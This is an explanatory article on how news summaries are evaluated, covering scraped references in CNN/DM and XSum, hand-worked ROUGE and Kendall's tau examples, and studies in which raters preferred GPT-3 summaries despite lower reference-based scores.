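# Human preference for model-written news summaries over human references, and the inverted correlation of reference-based metrics

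## How are news summaries scored against a reference?

Automatic news summarisation uses a computer program to turn a news article into a short text that keeps its main points. Researchers have mostly compared these programs using a similarity score, which measures how much of the wording of a reference summary, written by a person for the same article, also appears in the program's summary. The score costs almost nothing to compute, so researchers can use it on a test set of ten thousand articles, while a study with human raters typically covers about a hundred.

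In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett asked people to choose among summaries of recent news articles. The raters preferred summaries by GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, to those by the best system built for summarization. Yet GPT-3 scored lower than the purpose-built systems on the usual measures of similarity to a reference, by about seven points on one common measure, a very large gap by the field's standards. These raters never saw the reference summaries. In related studies, raters did see them and rated them below model-written summaries, and some researchers found a negative correlation between similarity scores and human ratings. How surprising these results are depends on what the scores count and where the references came from.

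### Where the references come from

Commissioned references, which people write as summaries because a researcher asks or pays for them, are expensive. The American standards institute NIST gathered some for its Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of shared evaluations, with several human summaries for each news story. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2003 and 2004 sets hold only 624 and 500 pairs of article and summary, which is too few to train a large neural network. Dataset builders therefore looked for text already on news pages that could pass for a summary. References collected this way are called scraped references.

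CNN and the Daily Mail both put a few bullet points with each article on their websites. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected these bullets from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. They used them to make a reading test, in which a program had to use the article to recover a name hidden in a bullet. A year later, Nallapati and colleagues changed the collection script to put all of an article's bullets back in their original order. They treated the result as a summary, with each bullet as a sentence, though nobody had written the bullets as a paragraph. The resulting dataset, CNN/DM, has 286,817 article-summary pairs for training and 11,487 for testing. The average training article has 766 words, and its reference summary has 53, in a little under four sentences.

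In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) wanted a task that a program could not solve by copying. BBC articles open with an introductory sentence, which is labelled in the page's code and typically written by the article's author. To build the XSum dataset (for "extreme summarisation"), they took 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and used this sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the input. The average reference has 23 words and the average article 431.

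In one of their examples, the reference is about a man and a child who died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text names the beach, places it south-west of Lisbon and mentions a middle-aged man and a young girl, so a summariser has to generalise from these details to produce anything like the reference. Sometimes this is impossible because a fact appeared only in the deleted sentence, which is one way a reference comes to contain claims that its article does not support.

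An extractive summary copies sentences or passages from the article, while an abstractive summary rephrases them and may use words the article does not contain. XSum calls for more abstractive writing than CNN/DM. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum's references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% and 54% for the CNN half of CNN/DM.

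### ROUGE, worked by hand

The most widely used similarity score is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Among its variants, ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

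Let S be the summary and R the reference, and let c(g) be the number of times a word sequence g occurs in a text. For sequences of length n, the number of matches is

$$M_n=\sum_{g}\min\big(c_S(g),\,c_R(g)\big)$$

The minimum stops a summary from earning credit by repeating a word. Dividing the matches by the number of sequences in the reference gives recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers. Dividing them by the number in the summary gives precision, the share of the summary that has a match. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

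$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{2M_n}{|S|_n+|R|_n}\qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,\text{LCS}(S,R)}{|S|+|R|}$$

Here |S|ₙ is the number of sequences of length n in the summary, |S| is its number of words, and LCS is the length of the longest common series. For texts of several sentences, the usual software applies the ROUGE-L idea sentence by sentence. Older work reported only recall. Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 because recall favours long summaries. Each extra word is another chance of a match, and recall doesn't penalise words that fail to match.

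Suppose the reference is "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks", which has ten words, and a program writes, "After engineers found cracks, the council closed the bridge." All nine of the summary's words appear in the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 9 / (9 + 10), or 0.95. The summary contains eight two-word sequences and the reference nine. Six of the summary's sequences match, all but "cracks the" and "the bridge", so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 6 / (8 + 9), or 0.71. The changed order of the clauses lowers ROUGE-L the most. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both is "the council closed the bridge", which has five words, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (9 + 10), or 0.53.

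Now take two other candidates and score them in the same way.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| After engineers found cracks, the council closed the bridge. | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Officials shut the ageing crossing when inspectors spotted fractures. | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| The council opened the old bridge after engineers found cracks. | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The paraphrase in the middle row is as good a summary as the one above it, and it includes the age of the bridge, which the other omits. Its only match with the reference is a single "the". The sentence in the bottom row is false, but it has the highest ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores.

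Researchers who used ROUGE knew about these limitations. Nallapati and colleagues remarked in 2016 that their model's summaries were often meaningful and relevant even when they differed from the reference, and that word matching missed this. Several researchers built versions that give credit for synonyms, but none was widely adopted, according to *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), and plain ROUGE stayed the default. Researchers hoped that chance differences in wording would cancel out over thousands of articles, so that a system with better summaries should, on average, match more of the reference's words.

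Papers usually report ROUGE scores in points, which are averages over a test set multiplied by 100. News stories put the main facts first, so copying an article's first three sentences serves as a crude baseline summary. On CNN/DM this baseline scores 40.2 points of ROUGE-1, and the 13 neural systems that Kryściński and colleagues examined all scored between 39.5 and 41.6. On XSum, where each article's original first sentence has been removed, copying the first remaining sentence scores only 16.3.

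Two newer metrics are designed to give credit for similar content even when the wording differs. BERTScore matches words in the summary with words in the reference by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent words in context), so "shut" can earn credit against "closed". QAEval, a question-answering metric, generates questions from the reference and scores the proportion that can be answered correctly from the summary. Both are still reference-based metrics, because a summary loses credit if it covers different points from the reference. A reference-free metric doesn't use the reference at all and may, for example, generate its questions from the article instead.

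### Which summarisers learned from the references

PEGASUS and the newer BRIO, which appeared in 2022, are both fine-tuned summarisers. Their developers took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on pairs of articles and reference summaries from one dataset. PEGASUS's earlier training already resembled summarising, because the developers removed important sentences from documents and trained the model to generate them from the remaining text. BRIO had the best reported results on both CNN/DM and XSum when Goyal and colleagues chose it for their comparison.

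Fine-tuning teaches a model the length and style of its dataset's summaries along with the task. The CNN/DM version of BRIO produces three or four sentences that stay close to the article's wording, while the XSum version produces one sentence that departs from it more. This affects ROUGE scores considerably, because a fine-tuned summariser has trained on hundreds of thousands of summaries like the references in the test set.

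GPT-3 needs no such training. It is a prompted model, which means the user supplies the article with an instruction, such as "summarise this in three sentences", and the model generates a continuation. The version in the 2022 study, text-davinci-002, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on many kinds of written request. OpenAI did not publish the exact training details, but the preceding version had learned from summarisation requests, among others. As far as Goyal and colleagues knew, that version had not been trained on CNN/DM or XSum, so GPT-3 had not been taught to make its summaries of CNN articles look like CNN's bullet points.

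T0 is easy to misclassify because users prompt it in the same way as GPT-3, a larger model. But T0's training covered a range of tasks that included the standard summarisation datasets, so it was trained on the kind of references that the metrics use. A comparison of T0 with GPT-3 is therefore affected by their different exposure to such references.

### Checking a metric against people

To test a metric, researchers have people rate several systems' summaries of the same articles, then compute the correlation between those ratings and the metric's scores. They can compute this correlation at two levels, and the results can differ widely.

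For a summary-level correlation, one compares scores with ratings separately for each article, across the systems' summaries of it, and then averages over the articles. This tests whether the metric can pick the better of several summaries of one document, as *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) puts it. For a system-level correlation, the averaging comes first. Every system gets one mean score and one mean rating, and the correlation is between these two lists. With N articles, S systems, a metric m, human ratings h and a correlation measure K, the definition in *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) is

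$$K^{sys}=K\left(\left[\tfrac1N\sum_i m(s_{i1}),\dots,\tfrac1N\sum_i m(s_{iS})\right],\left[\tfrac1N\sum_i h(s_{i1}),\dots,\tfrac1N\sum_i h(s_{iS})\right]\right)$$

where s with the subscripts i and j is the summary of article i by system j. The system level is the one that matters for a claim such as "GPT-3 is better than BRIO". It is also kinder to a noisy metric, because an average over many articles smooths out accidents like those in the bridge example.

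For K many researchers use Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. One goes through every pair of systems and asks whether the metric and the raters put the same one ahead. If P pairs agree and Q pairs disagree, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for n systems. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. (A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.) Here are four imaginary systems:

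| System | ROUGE-1 | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 3.6 |
| B | 43 | 4.1 |
| C | 40 | 3.9 |
| D | 38 | 3.2 |

The four systems form six pairs. The metric puts A above B and C, but the raters put A below both, so the metric and raters disagree on those two pairs and agree on the other four. Tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. If we replace D with a system that has the same ROUGE score but the highest rating, 4.6, the three pairs that involve D change from agreement to disagreement. That leaves one agreement and five disagreements, so tau becomes (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. Replacing one system has produced an inverted correlation, in which systems with higher scores tend to have lower ratings.

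It is also weak evidence, because four systems are very few. If a metric had no relation at all to human ratings, every order of the systems would be equally likely. Tau would then average zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

If a metric ranks systems at random, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is about 0.22 for 12 systems and 0.64 for three. Three systems have only six possible orders, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of completely reversing the human ranking, which gives a tau of −1. With four systems, a tau of −0.67 or lower is equally likely. A reported tau therefore means little without the number of systems. The standard deviation also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only chance ordering and leaves out the noise from rating a small sample of articles.

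### What researchers trusted before 2022

Lin had tested ROUGE on the DUC data, with commissioned references and the systems of the day, and found even a single reference sufficient. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues tested it under the conditions in which people were by then using it. Five judges rated each summary that 13 neural systems produced for 100 CNN/DM articles, scoring relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. For the full set of systems, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the ratings (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) was at most 0.08. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, was about 0.3. Extra references should make a word count fairer, but they did not help, and with ten per article the Pearson correlation was at most 0.05.

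These low figures are presumably averages over many articles, so they are closer to summary-level correlations than to system-level ones and do not show that ROUGE was useless for comparing systems. Only three of the 13 systems were extractive, and a single ranking of three systems without ties can only give a tau of 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, yet the study reports values such as 0.45 for them.

At the system level ROUGE did better. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) had three experts rate the output of 16 neural systems on 100 CNN/DM articles, along with the references, which did not score well. Against these ratings, and with 11 references per article, ROUGE-1 reached a tau of 0.53 for consistency, 0.52 for fluency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. ROUGE-L ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. With 16 systems, tau has a standard deviation of a little under 0.2 by chance, so only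 the ROUGE-1 figures for consistency, fluency and relevance are clearly above zero. BERTScore beat ROUGE-1 only for relevance, and only slightly. SummaQA, a question-answering metric that works from the article, did better than ROUGE-1 for consistency, at 0.60, but worse for the other three qualities.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, then examined which pairs of systems produce such correlations. They surveyed recent conference papers and found an average improvement on CNN/DM of half a point of ROUGE-1, so they recomputed tau using only pairs of systems within half a point of each other. ROUGE's tau fell from 0.45 over all pairs to 0.08 over the close pairs on the SummEval ratings, and from 0.73 to 0.0 on those of REALSumm, a similar collection with 25 systems. ROUGE therefore did about as well as chance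 at judging improvements of the size researchers usually reported. BERTScore did better, but its tau on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

Some of that drop may come from the human ratings. The closest fifth of SummEval's pairs contains only about 24 comparisons, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may be too few ratings to separate systems of nearly equal quality. When they drew fresh samples from the rated articles, the resulting human rankings agreed with one another at a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. The confidence intervals for the correlations were also wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the standard method gave a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84.

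ROUGE appeared more reliable when the gap between systems was large. The REALSumm systems fall into groups of low, medium and high quality, roughly five ROUGE points apart, and most of ROUGE's positive correlation came from pairs in different groups. Deutsch and colleagues found it unsurprising that a gap of five to ten points puts two systems in the right order. They also found this somewhat reassuring, because even if a single half-point gain might be illusory, steady gains over the years would probably add up to better summaries. According to Goyal and colleagues, the accepted view in 2022 was that small improvements in ROUGE or BERTScore were unreliable, but differences of about five ROUGE points or more tracked what people prefer.

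That was a fair reading of the data, but nearly all the neural systems in SummEval had been trained on CNN/DM's references. The exception was a version of GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, that had not been trained to summarise. The experts ranked it second from the bottom for consistency, fluency and relevance. SummEval included no strong summariser that had not been trained on the references, so it could not show whether a five-point deficit would mean the same thing for such a system.

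## What did the 2022 GPT-3 study find, and what did it leave untested?

GPT-3 appeared to be the kind of summariser that SummEval lacked. Goyal and colleagues compared it with BRIO and T0 in a paper posted in September 2022 and revised in May 2023. They asked people to choose the best and worst of the three systems' summaries of recent articles. Separately, they computed automatic scores for the same systems on older articles, which had reference summaries.

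### What the raters chose

The raters judged summaries of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles. The articles dated from March to June 2022, so they were unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data. BRIO's CNN/DM version summarised the CNN articles, and its XSum version summarised the BBC articles. GPT-3 received each article with an instruction to summarise it in a set number of sentences.

Three people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay study participants, judged the summaries of each article. Each rater picked a best and a worst summary, with ties allowed, and explained the choices in writing. Goyal and colleagues didn't define a good summary, but they told raters to check the facts carefully and mark down any summary with factual errors.

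| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

Each figure is the percentage of articles on which a system won the majority vote. The "best" columns add up to more than 100 because of ties.

Raters preferred GPT-3's summaries on both sets of articles, but BRIO ranked above T0 on the CNN articles and below it on the BBC ones. Raters who disliked T0's CNN summaries complained most often that they were short, or that they included irrelevant details such as long quotations and missed key points. Some also found them less coherent. Complaints about BRIO's BBC summaries matched a known weakness of models trained on XSum, which tend to state things that the article does not support. T0 was also trained on XSum, but Goyal and colleagues suggest that the many other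 tasks in its training helped offset what it learned from XSum's unreliable references.

The study's abstract describes the preference for GPT-3 as overwhelming, but the raters often disagreed. All three agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best on fewer than 30% of the articles. At least one rater chose BRIO's summary as the best on more than 60% of the CNN articles, as did at least one for T0's on the BBC articles. If every rater had picked one of the three summaries at random, each system would have received at least one vote on 70% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues concluded that choosing between two strong summaries is inherently ambiguous and that people value different things in a summary. They still considered GPT-3's overall lead large enough to trust.

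The size of GPT-3's lead is uncertain because 100 articles is a small sample. On the CNN articles, GPT-3 led BRIO by 22 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 points. On the BBC articles, it led T0 by 27 points, with about the same margin of error. GPT-3 was very probably the raters' favourite, but its true lead could be small or large.

Goyal and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with CTRLSum, a fine-tuned summariser that accepts a keyword along with the article, on keyword-focused summaries. They drew two names of people, places or organisations from each of the 100 CNN articles and asked 60 new participants which system's summary covered the article better with the given name in focus. A majority preferred GPT-3 for nearly 70% of the 200 article-name pairs, usually because its summaries were more coherent and gave more context for the information about the keyword.

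### What the reference-based metrics scored

For the automatic scores, Goyal and colleagues sampled 500 test articles from each of four datasets: CNN, Daily Mail, XSum, and Newsroom. Newsroom is another collection with scraped references. BRIO had no version trained on it, so they also added PEGASUS to the systems. The table gives ROUGE-L in points.

| Dataset | PEGASUS | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
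| CNN | 28.23 | 31.44 | 28.46 | 24.71 |
| Daily Mail | 36.65 | 39.21 | 33.95 | 28.08 |
| XSum | 39.63 | 41.04 | 35.84 | 20.60 |
| Newsroom | 35.68 | – | 21.41 | 22.18 |

GPT-3 trailed BRIO by 6.7 points on CNN, 11.1 on Daily Mail and 20.4 on XSum. According to the accepted view at the time, a gap of five points or more could be trusted, so these scores should have meant that BRIO's summaries were clearly better. On CNN and Daily Mail, GPT-3 even scored below the published results for copying an article's first three sentences. (On XSum it did beat copying.)

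The other reference-based metrics mostly ranked the systems in the same order. METEOR and BLEU, like ROUGE, count matching words, while MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares embeddings. BRIO beat GPT-3 on all of these metrics, and on QAEval, wherever Goyal and colleagues tested both systems. But some of the gaps were tiny. On CNN, the BERTScore results were 0.864 for BRIO, 0.859 for T0 and 0.858 for GPT-3. The paper also says that PEGASUS outscored GPT-3 on every reference-based metric, but its table shows that on CNN the two systems tied on BERTScore and GPT-3 led by 0.01 on METEOR.

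Goyal and colleagues report no correlation between the votes and the scores. Anyone can calculate Kendall's tau from their tables, though, by setting the CNN votes against the CNN scores and the BBC votes against those for XSum, which consists of BBC articles. Three systems make three pairs. On the BBC articles, the raters' order was GPT-3, T0, BRIO, and the ROUGE-L order was BRIO, T0, GPT-3. All three pairs disagree, so

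$$\tau_{\text{BBC/XSum}}=\frac{0-3}{3}=-1$$

On CNN the raters' order was GPT-3, BRIO, T0, and the ROUGE-L order was BRIO, T0, GPT-3. The two agree only that BRIO is better than T0, which gives

$$\tau_{\text{CNN}}=\frac{1-2}{3}=-\frac{1}{3}$$

Every other reference-based metric in the study gives the same two values, except that METEOR scores T0 and GPT-3 equally on CNN, so its tau there is zero. This agreement adds little evidence, because all the metrics compared the same summaries with the same references. Three systems are also too few to show much about correlation, since a random ordering would give a tau of −1/3 or lower half the time.

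The size of the gaps is better evidence than tau. A single pair of systems can refute the rule that a gap of more than five points can be trusted, provided that people really do prefer the lower-scoring system. GPT-3 and BRIO are such a pair on both sets of articles. So are T0 and BRIO on the BBC articles, where BRIO scored 5.2 points higher on ROUGE-L but raters chose its summary as the worst almost twice as often. T0 and BRIO had both trained on XSum's references, so GPT-3's unfamiliarity with the dataset can't explain ROUGE's error there. Raters liked the closer imitation less, which suggests that resembling an XSum reference did not make a summary much better. Goyal and colleagues judged XSum largely unsuitable for training summarisers meant for real use.

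### What Newsroom adds

T0 scored 3.8 to 15.2 ROUGE-L points higher than GPT-3 on CNN, Daily Mail and XSum. On Newsroom, it scored 0.8 points lower than GPT-3, which was also slightly ahead on all the other reference-based metrics. Newsroom was the only one of the four datasets that T0 had not been trained on. PEGASUS, which had been trained on Newsroom, scored more than 13 points higher than both models there.

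The Newsroom comparison is the study's most direct evidence that exposure to a dataset's references raises a model's scores. GPT-3 and BRIO differ in almost every way, including size, training and how a user operates them. The Newsroom comparison instead tests GPT-3 and T0 with the same metrics on a different dataset, and T0's advantage disappears where it hadn't seen the references. Goyal and colleagues concluded that reference-based metrics are unsuitable for judging prompted models, since the scores partly measure whether a model has learned the dataset's conventions.

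However, Newsroom is only one dataset, and it may differ from the others in ways that suit GPT-3 or hinder T0. Training on a dataset could also raise a model's score because the model learned to summarise that kind of article better. Nobody rated the Newsroom summaries, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model wrote better summaries or imitated the references more closely. The CNN votes help distinguish the two. T0 had trained on CNN's references and outscored GPT-3 by 3.8 points, yet raters named its summary the worst on 67% of the articles and GPT-3's on 9%.

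### Why metrics that ignore the reference did no better on CNN

If imitation of the references were the whole problem, reference-free metrics should have ranked the systems correctly. Goyal and colleagues tested seven of them. SUPERT and BLANC measure overall quality, and the other five check whether the article supports the summary's claims. The paper reports only the scores, but one can use them to calculate tau against the raters' order as before.

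| Metric | What it measures | Tau, CNN | Tau, BBC/XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERT | Similarity to the article's most important sentences | 0.33 | 1 |
| BLANC | How far the summary helps a language model with a comprehension task | 0.33 | 1 |
| QuestEval | Agreement between summary and article on the answers to questions | −1 | −0.33 |
| QAFactEval | The same, with a focus on factual errors | −0.33 | 1 |
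| FactCC | Probability that the article supports the summary | 0.33 | 1 |
| DAE | The same, checked for each grammatical link between words | −0.33 | 1 |
| SummaC | The same, checked sentence by sentence | −0.33 | 1 |

None of the seven metrics matched the raters' order on CNN, and only FactCC put GPT-3 first there. On XSum, six of the seven matched it exactly. Goyal and colleagues stressed that no metric matched the raters on both datasets, and called the metrics "completely ineffective" for GPT-3's summaries. That is too strong for the XSum scores, though there are reasons to doubt that the match there reflects the metrics' ability to judge summaries.

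One reason is that systems that rephrased more tended to score lower. XSum was the only dataset on which GPT-3's summaries were less abstractive than its rivals', and also the only one on which SUPERT and BLANC both scored GPT-3 above BRIO. A metric that simply rewarded copying would therefore look accurate on XSum and inaccurate on CNN. The XSum results can't show whether the metrics rewarded copying or detected factual errors, because BRIO both rephrased more than GPT-3 and was the system that raters faulted, so either kind of metric would have ranked it last.

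Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, had already found that two of these metrics, FactCC and DAE, depend heavily on copying. They compared both metrics' scores with SummEval's human ratings of factual consistency and with density, which is roughly the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article and doesn't measure whether a statement is true. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with density and only 0.36 with the human ratings. For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

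They then asked how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems. Over all pairs, density was right 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%, so the trained metrics did no better than a measure of copying. Among systems that copied little but were still rated highly for consistency, all three were right about 40% of the time or less, below the 50% expected by chance. These systems were all rated between 4.5 and 5 out of 5, so the human ranking of them is uncertain. Still, a new metric that Durmus and colleagues trained not to use density was right 59% of the time within this group, which supports their diagnosis. A strong summariser that rephrases, as GPT-3 did on CNN, is the kind of system that the older metrics ranked least accurately.

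Goyal and colleagues also suggest that FactCC and DAE may favour the style of reference summaries, because their developers trained them with such summaries as examples of correct output. This could happen even though neither metric uses the reference for the article being scored. QuestEval and QAFactEval do not use references at all, but their developers had tested them only on fine-tuned systems and had chosen their components to catch those systems' typical mistakes.

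On CNN, Daily Mail and Newsroom, GPT-3's summaries mostly scored low on metrics for factual support. Goyal and colleagues believed these scores were wrong, because they rarely found factual errors when they read the summaries. They checked informally, without counting errors, and the raters did not score factual accuracy separately. The study is therefore better evidence that the metrics did not match raters' overall preferences than that they measured factual accuracy poorly.

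### Votes and scores from different articles

The raters judged summaries of articles from 2022, while the metrics were computed on summaries of articles from before 2020, because the new articles had no references. A system could have done well on one set and badly on the other. GPT-3 may also have seen some of the older articles with their references during training. Goyal and colleagues noticed no difference in the quality of its summaries between the two sets, and memorizing references should have raised its ROUGE scores, so it can't explain why they were low.

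A later study filled this gap for CNN. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava and colleagues, 2023) used 100 of the 500 older CNN articles, with the summaries that Goyal and colleagues had released. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities used in SummEval.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Overall | ROUGE-L |
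|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.97 | 4.65 | 4.80 | 22.09 |
| BRIO | 4.57 | 4.65 | 4.88 | 4.48 | 4.65 | 28.20 |
| T0 | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 3.68 | 4.27 | 26.63 |

The raters' order and the ROUGE-L order each match the corresponding order in the 2022 study, so tau is again −1/3, this time for ratings and scores of the same summaries. GPT-3 was ahead on all four qualities, with its largest lead over BRIO in coherence. Its overall lead over BRIO was only 0.15 on a five-point scale, and Jain and colleagues give no margin of error for it. BRIO's overall rating was much closer to GPT-3's than to T0's, but its ROUGE-L score was closer to T0's and 6.1 points above GPT-3's, which looks like a very large difference.

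Jain and colleagues also tried BARTScore, used here without the reference to measure the probability a language model assigned to the summary given the article. It ranked GPT-3 last too. Their own method, which shows a language model four rated examples and then prompts it for a score, reproduced the raters' order on every quality. But that model was text-davinci-003, the direct successor to the model whose summaries ranked first, so its agreement with the raters may partly reflect a bias toward text like its own.

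Unlike the CNN result, the BBC result was not repeated in any of these studies, though it needs repeating more. BRIO's XSum version had trained on articles from 2010 to 2017, and about 30% of its summaries of the 2022 articles were faulty. Goyal and colleagues repaired these or generated new ones, which presumably helped BRIO in the vote. But a model that fails this often on new articles may have written better summaries of the older articles on which it earned its high ROUGE score. The tau of −1 could therefore exaggerate the disagreement between raters and metrics. The CNN result is less extreme but more reliable.

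### GPT-3's training, summary length and the absent references

OpenAI did not disclose the details of GPT-3's instruction tuning, which may have included summaries that people wrote for the company or had approved. If so, the study compared a model trained on summaries that people liked with models trained on text scraped from news pages, and GPT-3's success is weaker evidence of how well a model can summarise without examples. Goyal and colleagues replied that their argument needs only a system that people prefer and the metrics score lower. This reply is sound for their argument about metrics, but it doesn't cover the separate claim that prompting is a better way to build a summariser than fine-tuning. They were careful about that claim, writing that a model fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might well beat GPT-3, while more training on scraped references was unlikely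 to help.

The raters may also have favoured longer summaries, since short length was a common complaint about T0. Goyal and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 and 0.02 between differences in length and differences in votes on the two sets of articles. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in votes. But this check could miss a preference for longer summaries. If one system's summaries are nearly always longer by a similar amount, the difference in length hardly varies, and the correlation will be low even if raters like the extra detail. Later studies with other data have examined length more closely.

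The study's largest omission is that raters never saw the reference summaries. For each article, Goyal and colleagues showed them the output of GPT-3, BRIO and T0, and the 2022 articles had no stored references to add. The study is therefore no evidence that people prefer GPT-3's summaries to human ones. Raters preferred GPT-3 to BRIO, and BRIO's summaries were closer to the references, but that doesn't show that raters would also prefer GPT-3 to the references. A BRIO summary can resemble a reference in length and wording and still be worse, for instance because it gets a name or a number wrong. If CNN's bullet points were excellent and BRIO imitated them imperfectly, the votes and the ROUGE scores could have been the same.

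## Where do raters place the references when they see them?

People often don't distinguish between claims that model-written summaries beat scraped references, commissioned summaries, or the output of fine-tuned summarisers. The votes for GPT-3 over BRIO are evidence only about the comparison with fine-tuned summarisers. The evidence about scraped references comes mainly from older studies, in which people rated the references alongside model output. The models in those studies are far behind current ones, and most of the models that beat CNN/DM's references had learned to summarise by imitating those references.

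### CNN/DM's references against their imitators

*PEGASUS* (2019), the paper that introduced the model of that name, reports an early comparison. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw an article with its reference and several model summaries, and rated the reference and each model summary from 1 to 5. On CNN/DM the references averaged 3.1 and PEGASUS 3.6, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. On XSum both averaged 3.0, and on a set of Reddit posts both averaged 3.2.

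The CNN/DM lead is less certain than it looks, because in a second experiment the references averaged 3.2 and the fully trained PEGASUS only 3.3. A version trained on just 1,000 CNN/DM examples averaged 3.6, although the full version had the higher ROUGE-2 score, 21.5 against 19.4. The ratings are too noisy to prove that the extra training on references made the summaries worse, but they show no benefit to readers.

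SummEval's ratings are more detailed. Fabbri and colleagues recruited three experts who had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The experts read each article and rated its summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. These are their average ratings for the references and some of the systems:

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
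|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| PEGASUS | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.26 |
| Pointer Generator (2017) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |

Raters scored three fine-tuned summarisers, BART, T5 and PEGASUS, above the references on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They also scored summaries copied from the article's opening above the references on all four. The gap was largest on coherence and very small on fluency. The full results cover 17 sets of summaries, including two versions of PEGASUS. Of these, 14 beat the references on consistency, 12 on coherence, and 10 each on fluency and relevance.

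The experts complained that many references contained links or teasers for other stories, which they treated as invented or irrelevant. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. Joining CNN/DM's bullet points into a paragraph also hurt coherence.

Five Mechanical Turk workers also rated each summary, and their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues print the workers' scores for only two references. The workers gave the Falcao reference 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 2.3. The low marks for SummEval's references therefore come from three experts, who reviewed their largest disagreements in a second round where they could see one another's scores. That round raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is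 chance.

The experts may also have recognised the references. Each group of summaries on the screen included the reference as a common point of comparison, so raters saw the same text several times for each article. Fabbri and colleagues also did not control length. BART's summaries averaged 62 words and T5's 60, compared with 53 for a typical CNN/DM reference and 87 for the copied openings.

### How much of the gap was length?

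*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) examined summary length directly. The OpenAI team hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For CNN/DM, the raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 and could check it against the article. The researchers instructed them to care less about smooth sentences because the references had started as bullet points.

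| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 |
| CNN/DM reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI model, fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 |
| OpenAI model, trained on Reddit with human feedback | 175 | 5.25 |

T5 gives the cleanest comparison because its summaries were as long as the references, and raters scored them 0.38 points higher. OpenAI's own fine-tuned model scored slightly below the references, so fine-tuning on CNN/DM did not always make a model's summaries score higher. T5 also took more of its text from the article, about 69% against 37% for the references by a measure of word pairs shared in the same order, which gave it fewer chances to make unsupported claims.

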